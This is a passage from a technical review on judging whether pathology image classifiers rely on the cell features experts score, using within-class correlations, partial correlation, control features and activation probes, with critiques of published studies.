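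To calculate the within-class correlation, the researcher subtracts the class's mean score from each score and the class's mean logit from each logit, then correlates the remainders. Reporting the two classes separately is also useful, since a relation may exist in only one of them.

The classes have to be the true diagnoses. Grouping the cells by the network's prediction, or dropping the cells it misclassified, selects images by the output under study and distorts the correlation. The classes also have to be narrow enough not to mix different kinds of cancer. A "malignant" class that combines low-grade and high-grade cancers is still a pooled sample, and if the two differ in both chromatin and stain, the false correlation returns.

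### Labels that come from the scores

A label is circular if it was derived from the same feature scores that later serve as the reference. A diagnosis of NIFTP is partly circular because it requires a nuclear score of 2 or 3.

If the labels were derived from the expert scores, an accurate classifier's output will correlate with those scores whatever cue it uses. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the label marks the upper half of them. The label then has a correlation of 0.80 with the score. If a network's yes-or-no output matches 90% of the labels, and its mistakes are unrelated to the score, the output has a correlation of 0.80 with the label and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 with the score.

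Looking within each class removes this effect but can introduce another. Suppose the three categories of the short thyroid scheme each score 0 or 1 equally often and are unrelated across all tumours. Four combinations total 2 or more, one with all three features and three that each lack one. In this group, a tumour that scores 0 for chromatin must score 1 for both size and membrane, so each pair of categories has a correlation of −0.33. A network that relied on size alone would appear to treat abnormal chromatin as a sign of benignity. Entering all three scores in one regression removes this artefact, since chromatin adds nothing once size is in the model.

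Correlating expert scores with the classifier's output is more informative when the training labels come from another source, such as a genetic test or the patient's later course. In *Interpretable Survival Prediction for Colorectal Cancer using Deep Learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2020) trained their network on how long patients survived the disease. Any relation between its risk scores and the tumour grade therefore cannot come from how somebody defined the label.

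### Features that occur together

Even with independent labels and a single diagnosis, cell features tend to occur together. Suppose a network uses only nuclear size, and its output has a correlation of 0.9 with size among malignant cells. If size and chromatin have a correlation of 0.7 in those cells, the output will have a correlation of about 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with chromatin. On its own, 0.63 would look like good evidence that the network responds to chromatin.

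Partial correlation helps here. It takes the part of the output that size does not predict and the part of the chromatin score that size does not predict, and correlates the two. With *Z* for the logit, *C* for chromatin and *N* for nuclear size:

partial correlation of *Z* and *C* = (*r*(*Z*,*C*) − *r*(*Z*,*N*) × *r*(*C*,*N*)) / √((1 − *r*(*Z*,*N*)²) × (1 − *r*(*C*,*N*)²))

In the example the numerator is 0.63 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0, which is the right answer.

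The formula gives the right answer only if the size scores are accurate. If their reliability is 0.5, rater error lowers the correlation between output and size from 0.9 to 0.64, and the correlation between chromatin and size from 0.7 to 0.49. Even with perfect chromatin scores, the partial correlation for chromatin is then 0.47 instead of 0, because adjusting for a noisy size score removes only part of the effect of size. The partial correlation for size, adjusted for chromatin, is 0.48, so the feature that the network uses looks about as important as the one it doesn't use.

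Averaging three raters' size scores still leaves a false partial correlation of 0.32 for chromatin. This matters especially for thyroid cells, where size was the least reliable feature. If software can measure the nucleus, it is better to adjust for that measurement than for the grade. Otherwise the researcher can correct all three correlations for reliability before using the formula.

Adjusting for every available variable is also risky. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, reject the common belief that extra covariates cannot harm a predictive model. With cell features, a similar problem arises when the cells in a sample are all about the same size. The nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio is then nearly the same measurement as nuclear size, so adjusting for the ratio removes the relation the researcher wanted to measure.

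### Low correlations despite reliance

The most avoidable cause of a low correlation is using probabilities instead of logits. Suppose four malignant cells have chromatin scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 and logits of 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation between score and logit is 1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.982, 0.998, 0.9997 and 0.99995. Their correlation with the scores is 0.84, and nearly all of it is due to the first cell. If the software rounds to two decimals, the other three cells all have a probability of 1.00, so no correlation can be calculated among them.

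This compression, called saturation, is common in accurate classifiers. *Image-based explainable artificial intelligence accurately identifies myelodysplastic neoplasms* (Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports confidence scores close to 1.0 for many correct diagnoses from bone marrow. If only probabilities are available, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) recovers the logit, provided the file kept enough decimals. A network with more than two classes has one raw output per class, and adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The quantity to correlate with the expert scores is therefore the difference between two outputs, such as malignant minus benign.

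A narrow range of scores also lowers the correlation. If the correlation is 0.7 among cells whose scores have an SD of 1.5, it falls to 0.31 among cells whose scores have an SD of 0.5, even though the network responds to the feature in the same way. Rater error lowers the correlation further, by the factor worked out earlier.

A within-class correlation of zero does not prove that a network ignores a feature, because the network may use the feature as a threshold. The Paris System uses the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio this way. Suppose a network gives every cell with a ratio above 0.7 a logit of about +3 and every other cell a logit of about −3, with small random differences between cells. If all the malignant cells lie above 0.7 and all the benign ones below, the pooled correlation is high and the within-class correlation is 0. This network relies only on the ratio, but it produces the same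 pattern as the network that responded only to stain colour.

Borderline cells can be used to tell the two networks apart. If 20% of the malignant cells have ratios below 0.7, and the ratios are spread evenly over their range, the correlation among malignant cells rises to almost 0.7. If only 5% are below the threshold, it is nearly 0.4. Plotting logit against score for each class would show the step directly, unlike a single correlation.

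A network's reliance on a feature is harder to detect when other features can substitute for it. Imagine a network that gives a high logit to any cell with at least one of dark chromatin, an irregular membrane or a large nucleus. Suppose each feature is present in 80% of malignant cells, independently of the others. Fewer than 1% of these cells lack all three, so the logit hardly varies among them, and its correlation with each feature is only 0.18. To see what chromatin contributes, the researcher would have to look at cells with smooth membranes and small nuclei, which make up 4% of malignant cells.

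Finally, a correlation with the total expert score can hide how the network uses individual features. If eight features vary equally and independently, a network output that tracks one of them perfectly has a correlation of only 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 with their sum. If the output depends on two features in opposite directions, its correlation with the sum can be zero.

### Why logits solve only part of the problem

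Using logits does not guarantee that a severely abnormal cell will get a higher output than a mildly abnormal one. The training loss for a malignant cell with a logit of 4 is 0.018, whether its chromatin is slightly or extremely clumped. Training pushes both cells' logits upwards, but does not reward giving the more abnormal cell a higher logit.

A ranking may appear anyway, because a cell with more of a learned pattern often produces larger activations. A ranking is informative when it appears, but the network may still rely on the feature to separate the classes when there is no ranking.

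Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2023), in *A generalized framework to predict continuous scores from medical ordinal labels*, tested how well networks recover a fine ranking from coarse labels. They trained networks on ordered categories for an eye disease of premature babies, for knee osteoarthritis and for breast density, and turned the outputs into continuous scores. Experts had ranked 100 eye photographs and 100 knee X-rays by severity. The ordinary classifiers' scores had plateaus where they barely changed as severity rose. For the eye disease, the rank correlation with the experts' ranking, which compares order rather than values, was 0.84 for the ordinary classifier and 0.91 for a network whose training took the order of the categories into account. This benefit was not general, since the two types of training gave 0.86 and 0.85 for the knee.

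Two details limit what we can infer from these figures about ranking within a category. Hoebel and colleagues calculated the scores from probabilities, so saturation may explain some of the plateaus. They also pooled the categories. If a network sorts images perfectly into *k* equally large categories but orders them at random within each, the expected rank correlation is 1 − 1/*k*², which is 0.75 for two categories and 0.89 for three. The eye disease has three categories, so a correlation of 0.84 or even 0.91 is compatible with little or no ranking within them, at least if the categories were about equally common among the 100 photographs.

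Researchers who need a model to rank images by severity usually train it to do so. *DOSE* (2026) describes several methods that build the order of the severity grades into the training objective, and proposes another. A classifier trained only to separate benign from malignant does not have this order in its training objective.

In an extreme case, the network could lose all differences within a class. Neural collapse is the tendency of the final activations for training images with the same label to converge on a single point. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) reports strong collapse after 1,000 passes through the training data, but ordinary training usually stops much earlier. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse on four data sets during a standard training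 run. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) describes nearly complete collapse for handwritten digits but considerable variation in larger tasks.

Even the small differences that remain can carry information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged ten classes of everyday images into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", and trained a network on the five labels until its activations collapsed. They then recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy by clustering the remaining variation, so the network still encoded a distinction that its labels had left out. Such a distinction may or may not affect the logit.

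A researcher can check for this problem before collecting expert scores by comparing the standard deviation of the logits within each class with how much a logit changes when the crop shifts by a few pixels. If the two are similar, the logits contain little beyond noise within each class, and their correlation with any feature will be close to zero.

### Control features and patients

A within-class correlation is informative if the labels were not derived from the scores, the scores are reliable, and both the scores and the logits vary within each diagnosis. The study also needs control features that should be unrelated to the output, to measure how often the method finds a spurious relation.

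Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) provide a good model for this in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. They tested 23 outputs from skin lesion classifiers against the ABCD rule, a scoring scheme for melanoma that covers asymmetry, border, colour and structures visible under magnification. Software calculated the first three features, so most of the values were not experts' grades. They held the diagnosis fixed, ran three statistical tests for each combination of output and feature, and counted a result as positive if at least two of the tests were positive.

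Their four controls were the lesion's angle in the picture, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. The team counted two positives among the 92 combinations, both for the image number, but their published table shows a third, for random symmetry. The image-number results may not be false positives, because images from one source have consecutive numbers and the output may have correlated with something about the source.

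Given that background, the other results are more informative. Asymmetry and border were positive for all nine classifiers trained only to detect melanoma. The area of the coloured patches beside some lesions was also positive for 22 of the 23 outputs. These patches are a known shortcut because they appear only in images of benign lesions.

The study also shows that one type of test is not enough. For the magnified structures, a test for straight-line relations was positive for four outputs, while a test that also detects curved relations was positive for 20. Reimers and colleagues suggest that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without pushing the output towards any one diagnosis.

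For cell images, suitable controls include the angle of the nucleus, its position in the crop and the colour of an empty part of the slide. The last is the most valuable because it would have exposed the network that responded only to stain. A control should vary about as much as the feature scores and be about as reliable. Otherwise, it may show no correlation with the classifier's output only because it could not have correlated with anything.

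The remaining condition is to analyze the data by patient. If one patient's slide is heavily stained, raters may see all its chromatin as clumped, and the network may give all its cells high logits. Scores and logits would then correlate across patients even if the network ignores chromatin. Comparing cells from the same slide avoids this problem.

### A regression that combines these checks

One regression can hold the diagnosis, the other features and the patient fixed at once. For cell *i* from patient *j*:

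*z*ᵢⱼ = *a* + *c* × *D*ⱼ + *b*₁*S*₁ᵢⱼ + *b*₂*S*₂ᵢⱼ + … + *b*ₖ*S*ₖᵢⱼ + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*z* is the logit, *D* is 1 for a malignant diagnosis and 0 for a benign one, and *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the feature scores. The term *u* is a shift that all of one patient's cells share, and *e* is whatever remains. The coefficient *b*₁ is the difference in logit between two cells that have the same diagnosis, patient shift and other scores, but differ by one point on the first feature. If *b*₁ is 0.5 and the feature has grades from 0 to 3, the full range corresponds to 1.5 logits, which is a quarter of the gap between the classes in the example with mean logits of −3 and +3.

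The patient term can be a separate constant for each patient or a random draw from a bell curve. Separate constants restrict the comparison to cells from the same slide, and the diagnosis term then drops out because every cell from a patient has the same diagnosis. Treating the patient shifts as random keeps the diagnosis in the model and uses the data more efficiently, but it assumes that the shifts are unrelated to the scores, which is false if a heavy stain raises both. Adding each patient's mean score as a variable solves most of this problem, because the coefficient on the individual cell's score then describes only differences within patients.

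The coefficients are less certain when features occur together. If two features have a correlation of 0.7, each coefficient's standard error is 1.4 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and at a correlation of 0.9 it is 2.3 times as large. A product term, such as chromatin multiplied by membrane, can reveal features that substitute for each other, but estimating it requires many cells that have one feature and not the other.

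A high *R*², the share of variance that the model explains, can also be due mostly to the diagnosis. In the stain example, the diagnosis alone explains 90% of the variance in the logits, so a model with the diagnosis and useless feature scores would still have an *R*² of about 0.9. The relevant figure is how much of the remaining 10% the scores explain.

A classifier's output can depend on visible tissue features even when expert scores explain little of its variance. Wulczyn and colleagues regressed their network's risk scores on nine standard clinical and pathological variables, including tumour grade and spread to lymph nodes, and found that these explained 18% of the variance. The researchers then used a second network to sort small image patches into 200 groups by appearance, and regressed the risk scores on the amount of each group in a case. These amounts explained 73% of the variance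 in one set of patients and 80% in another. Most of the variation in the scores came from visible tissue features that the nine variables didn't capture.

Spisak shows that testing whether a partial correlation differs from zero can give false positives, even with the rank-based version, when the variables depart moderately from a bell curve or a straight-line relation, as classifier outputs often do. He instead shuffles the variable of interest many times in a way that preserves its relation to the diagnosis, and checks how often the shuffled values fit the output as well as the real ones. With a two-way diagnosis and one cell per patient, this means shuffling the scores among cells of the same class. With many cells per patient, the scores should be shuffled within each patient.

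A companion test does the reverse, checking whether the output still differs between diagnoses when the feature score is held fixed. If benign and malignant cells with the same chromatin score get very different logits, the network probably responds to something besides chromatin, although rater error can also produce a smaller difference. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, for example, applies both tests to predictions from brain scans.

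### Reading the result

| Pooled correlation | Within-class correlation | Further result | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | Scores or logits barely vary within classes | Agreement on the diagnosis only; the test could not have detected tracking |
| High | Near zero | Both vary, and the scores are reliable | No steady tracking within classes; the network may ignore the feature or use it as a threshold |
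| High | Clear | Disappears after adjustment for another feature | The output probably tracks the other feature, unless that score is simply the more reliable one |
| High | Clear | A control feature correlates as well | A shared cause, such as stain or image source, may explain the result |
| High | Clear | Disappears among cells from the same patient | Differences between patients or slides, not between cells |
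| Low | Clear | Survives all the checks | The output tracks a feature that differs little between the diagnoses |
| High | Clear | Survives all the checks | The output tracks the feature, or something unscored that accompanies it |

Even the last row shows only that the classifier's output tracks the feature, not that the classifier relies on it. The two studies of conditional dependence, one with the box and cross and the other with skin lesions, go further and conclude that a network uses a feature if its output and the feature remain related within a diagnosis. Their reasoning assumes that everything else in the image is independent of the feature under test, so nothing else could explain the relation. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge in the skin study that real features are not independent in this way. In cell images, for example, larger nuclei tend to have coarser chromatin even among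 cells with the same diagnosis.

Later work from the same laboratory in Jena changes the images instead. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, base this choice on a theorem about causal inference that observed associations cannot, in general, show what would happen if one variable were changed. The theorem applies here because asking whether a classifier relies on a feature means asking what would happen to its output if that feature were changed.

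Even the best pattern of correlations can mislead if the network relies on a feature that nobody scored. Suppose that feature is large nucleoli, and that among malignant cells it has a correlation of 0.9 with the logit and 0.8 with clumped chromatin. The logit will then have a within-class correlation of 0.72 with the chromatin score. That correlation may remain after adjusting for membrane and size, and it can hold among cells from a single slide, while the angle of the nucleus will show no relation to the output. Yet smoothing the chromatin without changing the nucleoli would not move the logit. Collecting more images with the same scores would not reveal that the network ignores chromatin.

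## What have studies found when they set classifier outputs beside experts' assessments?

A network that developers trained on pathologists' grades is expected to agree with those grades. Agreement is more informative if they trained it on genetic test results or survival instead. Other studies compare only accuracy or error rates, which reveal almost nothing about which features the network uses.

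### Networks trained on the experts' own scores

In *Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network*, Mori, Kaji and colleagues (2020) trained a network to grade the loss of granules in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Granule loss is a sign of myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease in which the bone marrow makes abnormal blood cells. Two experts discussed each cell and graded it from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). Of the 1,797 images, 134 showed some granule loss, 11 of them severe. The network detected 91.0% of the cells with granule loss and correctly gave a 0 to 97.7% of the other images.

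The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the system could score most of the images without granule loss correctly even if it couldn't detect granules. Those images included red blood cells, lymphocytes and plasma cells, and only 96 showed normal neutrophils. The system automatically gave a 0 to every cell that it did not classify as a granulocyte, the family that includes neutrophils.

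For the 134 cells with granule loss, the published counts show how well the grades themselves matched:

| Experts' grade | Network: 0 | Network: 1 | Network: 2 | Network: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 21 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The network matched the experts' grade for 72 of the 134 cells with granule loss (54%), but for only one of the 11 severe ones. The correlation between the two sets of grades, calculated from the counts, is 0.82 over all the images and 0.21 among the cells with granule loss. Part of the drop is due to the narrow range of grades in that group, where nearly all cells have a 1 or a 2. Still, the 0.82 comes mostly from separating cells with granule loss from everything else.

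Even these results probably overstate the network's performance. The experts reviewed the images it had misclassified, together with its output, and could then change their own grades. After this review, the number of cells graded as having granule loss rose from 125 to 134. The team also divided the images at random into training and test sets, so cells from the same smear could end up in both.

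Mori and colleagues tested whether their network relied on granules or on something that accompanies granule loss, such as a nucleus with too few lobes. They compared cells that had only granule loss with cells that had both abnormalities. A network that judged granule loss from the nucleus should do worse on cells with only granule loss, but theirs did better. It made errors of two or more grades in 7 of 168 of these cells (4%), compared with 15 of 65 cells with both abnormalities (23%).

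These numbers cannot be counts of cells, because they add up to 233 (168 + 65) and only 134 cells had granule loss. They look like sums of grades, since 46 × 1 + 77 × 2 + 11 × 3 = 233. The grades of the ten cells with large errors in the table also add up to 22, which is 7 + 15. The direction of the result is probably still right despite this mistake, but it is based on ten cells. The result also covers only one feature that the network might be using as a stand-in. Neutrophil granules are pink, so a network that responded to the overall colour of the cytoplasm would pass the same test.

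*Deep learning for fully-automated nuclear pleomorphism scoring in breast cancer* (Mercan, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2022) avoids the mixture of cell types because all its tumour images show breast cancer. It studies nuclear pleomorphism, or how abnormal the tumour nuclei look overall. Pathologists score this from 1 to 3 as one of the three parts of a breast cancer's grade. Ten pathologists scored 125 tumour regions, each shown beside normal tissue from the same patient. The team trained its network on the average of the ten scores, so the output could take any value between 1 and 3.

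On small patches of tissue, the classifier's output explained 76% of the variance in the average grade, which implies a correlation of at least 0.87. However, the patches are far from independent, because thousands of them came from a few dozen regions.

The team then applied the network to 118 whole slides that four other pathologists had graded. They divided its continuous output into three grades, which matched each pathologist's grades on 56% to 64% of the slides. They also measured agreement with quadratic kappa, which counts a two-grade difference four times as much as a one-grade difference. The network's average kappa with the four pathologists was 0.475, and only one pathologist had a higher average, at 0.497.

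A network can agree with pathologists more closely than they agree with each other. A quadratic kappa near 0.5 between pathologists corresponds to a reliability of about 0.5. By the formula for rater error, a network that returned the true average grade would then have a correlation of about √0.5 = 0.71 with one pathologist's grades. Some of the gap between 0.475 and 0.71 comes from rounding the output to three grades and from the strictness of one of the four pathologists, which kappa treats as disagreement. Correlating the unrounded output with the average of the four pathologists' grades would avoid most of this loss. If one pathologist's reliability is 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8, and a perfect network could reach a correlation of 0.89.

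Both studies show that a network can learn to predict an expert's score from images to some degree. These results don't apply to a network trained to make a diagnosis, which may never have learned to measure granules or pleomorphism, even if its images contain that information.

### Networks trained on genes or survival

Thyroid tumours allow a more informative comparison, because researchers can label them by their genes instead of their nuclei. In *Deep learning prediction of BRAF-RAS gene expression signature*, Dolezal, Trzcinska and colleagues (2020) trained a network on slides from a public archive to predict a score that combines the activity of 71 genes. The score runs from −1, for tumours that resemble those with a BRAF V600E mutation, to +1, for tumours that resemble those with a RAS mutation. The network's predictions explained 67% of the variance in the score on slides left out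 of training.

The team then applied the network to 115 tumours from its own hospital. The mean predicted score was 0.35 for NIFTP and −0.60 for classic papillary carcinoma. The predictions separated NIFTP from papillary carcinomas with an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen NIFTP had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen carcinoma. The AUC was still 0.98 when the team compared NIFTP only with carcinomas that, like NIFTP, grow mainly in follicles, so the presence of papillae cannot fully explain the separation.

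Dolezal and colleagues sorted small image tiles by the network's activations and examined them by eye, but did not compare the network's predictions with nuclear scores. Tiles with BRAF-like predictions tended to show follicles of varying size, scarring, and irregular or cleared nuclei. Tiles with RAS-like predictions showed small, tightly packed follicles and nuclei that varied in how abnormal they looked. Since the nuclei and the arrangement of the follicles changed together, looking at the tiles could not show which of them affected the output.

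Two details suggest that the arrangement matters. First, each tile covered about 300 micrometres with 299 pixels, so a nucleus 10 micrometres wide was only about ten pixels across, and a groove in it would have been barely visible. Second, the network predicted RAS-like scores for all seven benign adenomas in the set and for nearly every NIFTP, two groups that the nuclear score is supposed to separate. A positive prediction therefore does not correspond to a positive nuclear score, although the size of the prediction might still track individual features. The 0 to 24 scheme would suit a follow-up study because its cut-off was meant to separate the same two genetic groups.

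In *HRDPath*, Wu, Banda and colleagues (2026) correlated a network's output with nuclear features, but software measured the features and no pathologist graded them. The network predicts whether an ovarian cancer has a particular defect in DNA repair, which helps doctors choose a treatment. Its training labels came from sequencing the tumour's genome. On 480 slides from the ovary or fallopian tube, the predicted score had a correlation of 0.216 with the roundness of the nuclei and −0.161 with their elongation. The measurements came only from regions that the network had weighted highly.

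These correlations are weak, and the difference between the two genetic groups may explain most of them. Over all 720 slides, the correlation between output and roundness was 0.142. Tumours with the repair defect had rounder nuclei by 0.236 standard deviations, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.12 between roundness and the label. A network that reproduced the label perfectly, using some other cue, would therefore show almost the same correlation with roundness. It would help to measure the correlation within each genetic group, and to use slides from patients outside the training set, since 377 of the 480 slides came from patients in it.

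The software's measurements also need to be checked. A pathologist assessed 40 randomly chosen slides to check its estimates of how many cells were of each type. That check did not cover nuclear shape, so it cannot show whether a pathologist would agree with the software about which nuclei are round.

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict the repair defect from the averaged cell measurements alone, and reached an AUC of at most 0.593. The network reached 0.846 on its 29 test patients, so it must be using information that these averages leave out, such as nuclear details or the arrangement of the tissue.

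The gap is similar but clearer in Wulczyn and colleagues' colorectal survival network. The 200 groups of similar-looking patches explained far more of the variance in its risk scores than the nine clinical and pathological variables did. The researchers used adjusted *R*², which corrects for the number of variables, so the difference is not simply due to having 200 groups. Ten of the groups alone explained 57% of the variance in one set of patients and 61% in the other.

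Tumour grade, one of the nine variables, explains little of the network's output when each case is given a single grade, but the output still seems to track something close to grade from patch to patch. When three pathologists reviewed the ten groups of patches, those linked to high risk mostly contained intermediate- or high-grade tumour in small or solid clusters. Those linked to low risk typically contained lower-grade tumour that still formed glands. An expert score can therefore be only weakly related to the output because it is too coarse.

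However, none of the nine variables was a grade for one cell feature alone, and each group of patches mixes the appearance of nuclei, glands and surrounding tissue. The study therefore does not show how much of the variance is due to the nuclei.

### Similar accuracy

A different approach is to build one classifier from measured nuclear features, train a neural network on the same images, and compare their accuracy. Böhland, Tharun and colleagues (2021) did this for thyroid tumours in *Machine learning methods for automated classification of tumors*. Both methods classified tumours by whether their nuclei resembled those of papillary carcinoma.

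In the first method, software outlined each nucleus and took 36 measurements, including its area, outline smoothness, colour, texture and number of neighbouring nuclei. The classifier received the mean and standard deviation of each measurement for each patient. The second method fed the images directly to a standard convolutional network. On 156 tumours, the first method was 89.7% accurate and the second 89.1%.

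This result shows that measured nuclear features are enough to reach about 90% accuracy on these images, but not that the network relies on them. The two invented urine networks also had similar accuracies, yet one relied only on darkness and the other only on the membrane.

The second data set consisted of 133 tumours, many of them borderline cases, from the collection that Nikiforov and colleagues had used to define NIFTP. Accuracy was 83.5% with the measured features and 77.4% with the network. Since 103 of the 133 tumours had papillary-type nuclei, calling every tumour positive would also give 77.4%. The network's kappa of 0.35 shows that it did more than this, but its accuracy does not show what it had learned.

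Even the transparent classifier did not depend on the same measurements in both sets. The five most important measurements in the first set included the smoothness of the outline and the mean nuclear area. In the second, they included how much nuclei varied in area and perimeter. The team used different methods to rank the measurements in the two sets, which may explain part of the change. A network trained separately on each set could also rely on different features in each without the difference showing in its accuracy.

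### Comparing errors case by case

Böhland and colleagues break down their results on the first data set by diagnosis. This allows a calculation of how many errors the two methods could have had in common:

| Diagnosis | Tumours | Errors with measured features | Errors by the network | Most errors they could share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicular carcinoma | 32 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Follicular adenoma | 53 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
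| NIFTP | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Follicular variant of papillary carcinoma | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classic papillary carcinoma | 53 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 156 | 16 | 17 | 13 |

The two methods may have failed on 13 of the same tumours or on none. Unrelated errors would overlap on about two. Error consistency measures this overlap by applying the kappa formula to whether each answer was right or wrong:

error consistency = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

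Here *c*ₒ is the share of cases that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected if their errors are unrelated. For accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, *c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). For the thyroid tumours, *c*ₑ is 0.81. Error consistency would be 0.76 with 13 shared errors and −0.12 with none, and the published accuracies are compatible with either value.

In the urine example, the network that relies on darkness makes 8 errors in 100 cells and the one that relies on the membrane makes 10. They give different answers for the 14 cells that have only one of the two features, so they share two errors. *c*ₒ is 0.86, *c*ₑ is 0.836, and error consistency is 0.15. A researcher could tell from this low value, but not from the accuracies, that the two networks work differently.

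One of the two "classifiers" can be a pathologist, but the true diagnosis must then come from another source, such as a genetic test or the patient's later course. The comparison also requires each pathologist's answer for each case. Böhland and colleagues had only the number of votes for each diagnosis on the borderline tumours, but they could show that both methods did better where the pathologists agreed. On the 27 tumours with at least 80% agreement, accuracy was 100% for the measured features and 96.3% for the network. However, 25 of those tumours were positive, so calling all 27 positive would have given 92.6%.

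High error consistency is harder to interpret than low error consistency because some cases are difficult for everyone. Suppose that 20% of cases are borderline, and that two classifiers each get half of these wrong and 5% of the rest. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, their error consistency over all cases is 0.27. As with a pooled correlation, the remedy is to calculate error consistency separately for borderline and clear cases.

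Errors are most useful on images where a feature points to the wrong diagnosis. In the urine example, five benign cells have irregular membranes and five malignant cells have smooth ones. The network that relies on the membrane gets all ten wrong, while the one that relies on darkness gets only two wrong. A researcher with feature scores can pick out such cells in a real data set. Errors on these cells would not prove that a network relies on the membrane, because a network using an unscored feature that accompanies irregular membranes would fail on many of the same cells.

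### Shared errors without shared reasons

A study of breast lesions shows how classifiers can make the same mistakes for reasons that have little to do with cell features. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested four foundation models, which are large networks trained on many pathology images for general use. Each model turned small patches of a slide into lists of numbers called embeddings. A smaller network then used these embeddings to classify the slide as benign, atypical or malignant, with seven subtypes.

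Atypical lesions lie between harmless overgrowth and cancer. Hernandez and colleagues cite earlier research in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in about half of atypical cases and more than nine in ten invasive cancers. The networks were also weakest on the atypical slides, where all four misclassified the same 40%, compared with 6% of the benign slides and 12% of the malignant ones.

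All four networks misclassified the same 40% of the atypical slides, an overlap too large to be chance. If their errors were unrelated, each network would have had to misclassify about 80% of the atypical slides to produce that overlap, but their published scores imply that each misclassified at most 75%.

The networks and the pathologists therefore had the most trouble with the same category, but probably for different reasons. Atypical ductal hyperplasia, an overgrowth in the milk ducts, has the same kind of cells as low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the ducts. Pathologists separate them by extent, at about 2 mm or two duct spaces. The networks had no good measure of extent. They had also learned from labels that named only the most severe lesion on each slide, so 39% of the slides with marked atypical ductal hyperplasia carried that label. The marked lesion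 covered a median of 0.17% of an atypical slide. Four networks trained on the same labels and the same small lesions could easily fail on the same slides, whichever cell features each one used.

The networks gave too mild a diagnosis to 50% to 60% of the slides with ductal carcinoma in situ, far more often than practising pathologists did. The pathologists' rates come from an earlier study of different slides, so nobody can check whether the networks and pathologists would have misdiagnosed the same cases.

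Hernandez and colleagues also tested a set of measured features on regions that experts had outlined. These features separated usual hyperplasia, which is harmless, from atypical hyperplasia with an AUC of 0.77. Adding them to the embeddings did not improve on the embeddings alone, so the team concludes that the embeddings seem to contain this information already.

That would mean the foundation models encode the measured features. But the embeddings could instead contain different information that separates the two lesions at least as well. The choice of measurements limits the conclusion further. The team had planned to use 23 measurements of nuclei, but these were not available on its server, so it used 19 measurements of cell nests instead. None covered chromatin texture, which had separated these lesions better than nuclear size and shape in an earlier study. A direct test of encoding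 would be to predict each nuclear feature from the embeddings, without using the diagnosis.

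## Can the network's internal activations be tested against the experts' features?

A researcher can test whether a network encodes a feature by using a simple model, called a probe, to predict the experts' scores for that feature from the network's activations. Some methods also use the probe to test whether the network relies on the feature. They check whether the network's output rises as the activations move in the direction that raises the probe's predicted score. This second test is less reliable because the direction can mix several features.

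### How a probe works

Suppose a pathologist has graded chromatin in 1,000 cells from patients who were not in the classifier's training set. The researcher runs each cell through the classifier and records the activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ of one layer, then fits a weighted sum to the grades:

predicted score = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ + *c*

The fit uses cells from perhaps 70% of the patients and usually includes a penalty on large weights. The probe then predicts the grades of the remaining patients' cells, and the researcher calculates:

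*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the scores and their mean)

An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Rater error limits how high *R*² can go. If one pathologist's grades have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect probe would have an expected *R*² of only 0.5, so 0.4 would be a good result.

The probe should be simple because a complex one could learn to compute the feature itself, as a second neural network could from the raw pixels. A complex probe's success would therefore be little evidence about the classifier.

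Two control probes help to interpret the result, one of which predicts shuffled scores. With 300 cells and 2,048 activations, a weighted sum without a penalty can normally match any set of scores, even shuffled ones, exactly on the cells used for fitting. On new patients, the *R*² for shuffled scores should be about zero. A clearly higher value suggests a mistake, such as including cells from one patient in both the fitting and test sets.

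Shuffling the scores only among cells with the same diagnosis is a stricter control. In the earlier example of a classifier that responded only to stain colour, the difference between benign and malignant cells accounted for 64% of the variance in the chromatin grades, so a probe could reach an *R*² of 0.64 for chromatin from the diagnosis alone. A probe for the shuffled scores would also reach 0.64, which would show that the first probe's result reflected the diagnosis and not chromatin itself.

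The other control is a probe on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. Random filters still respond differently to dark and pale areas, so a probe may easily predict nuclear size and darkness from their outputs. If a probe predicts a feature no better from the trained network than from the untrained one, the feature is present in the trained network's activations, but there is no evidence that training contributed to it.

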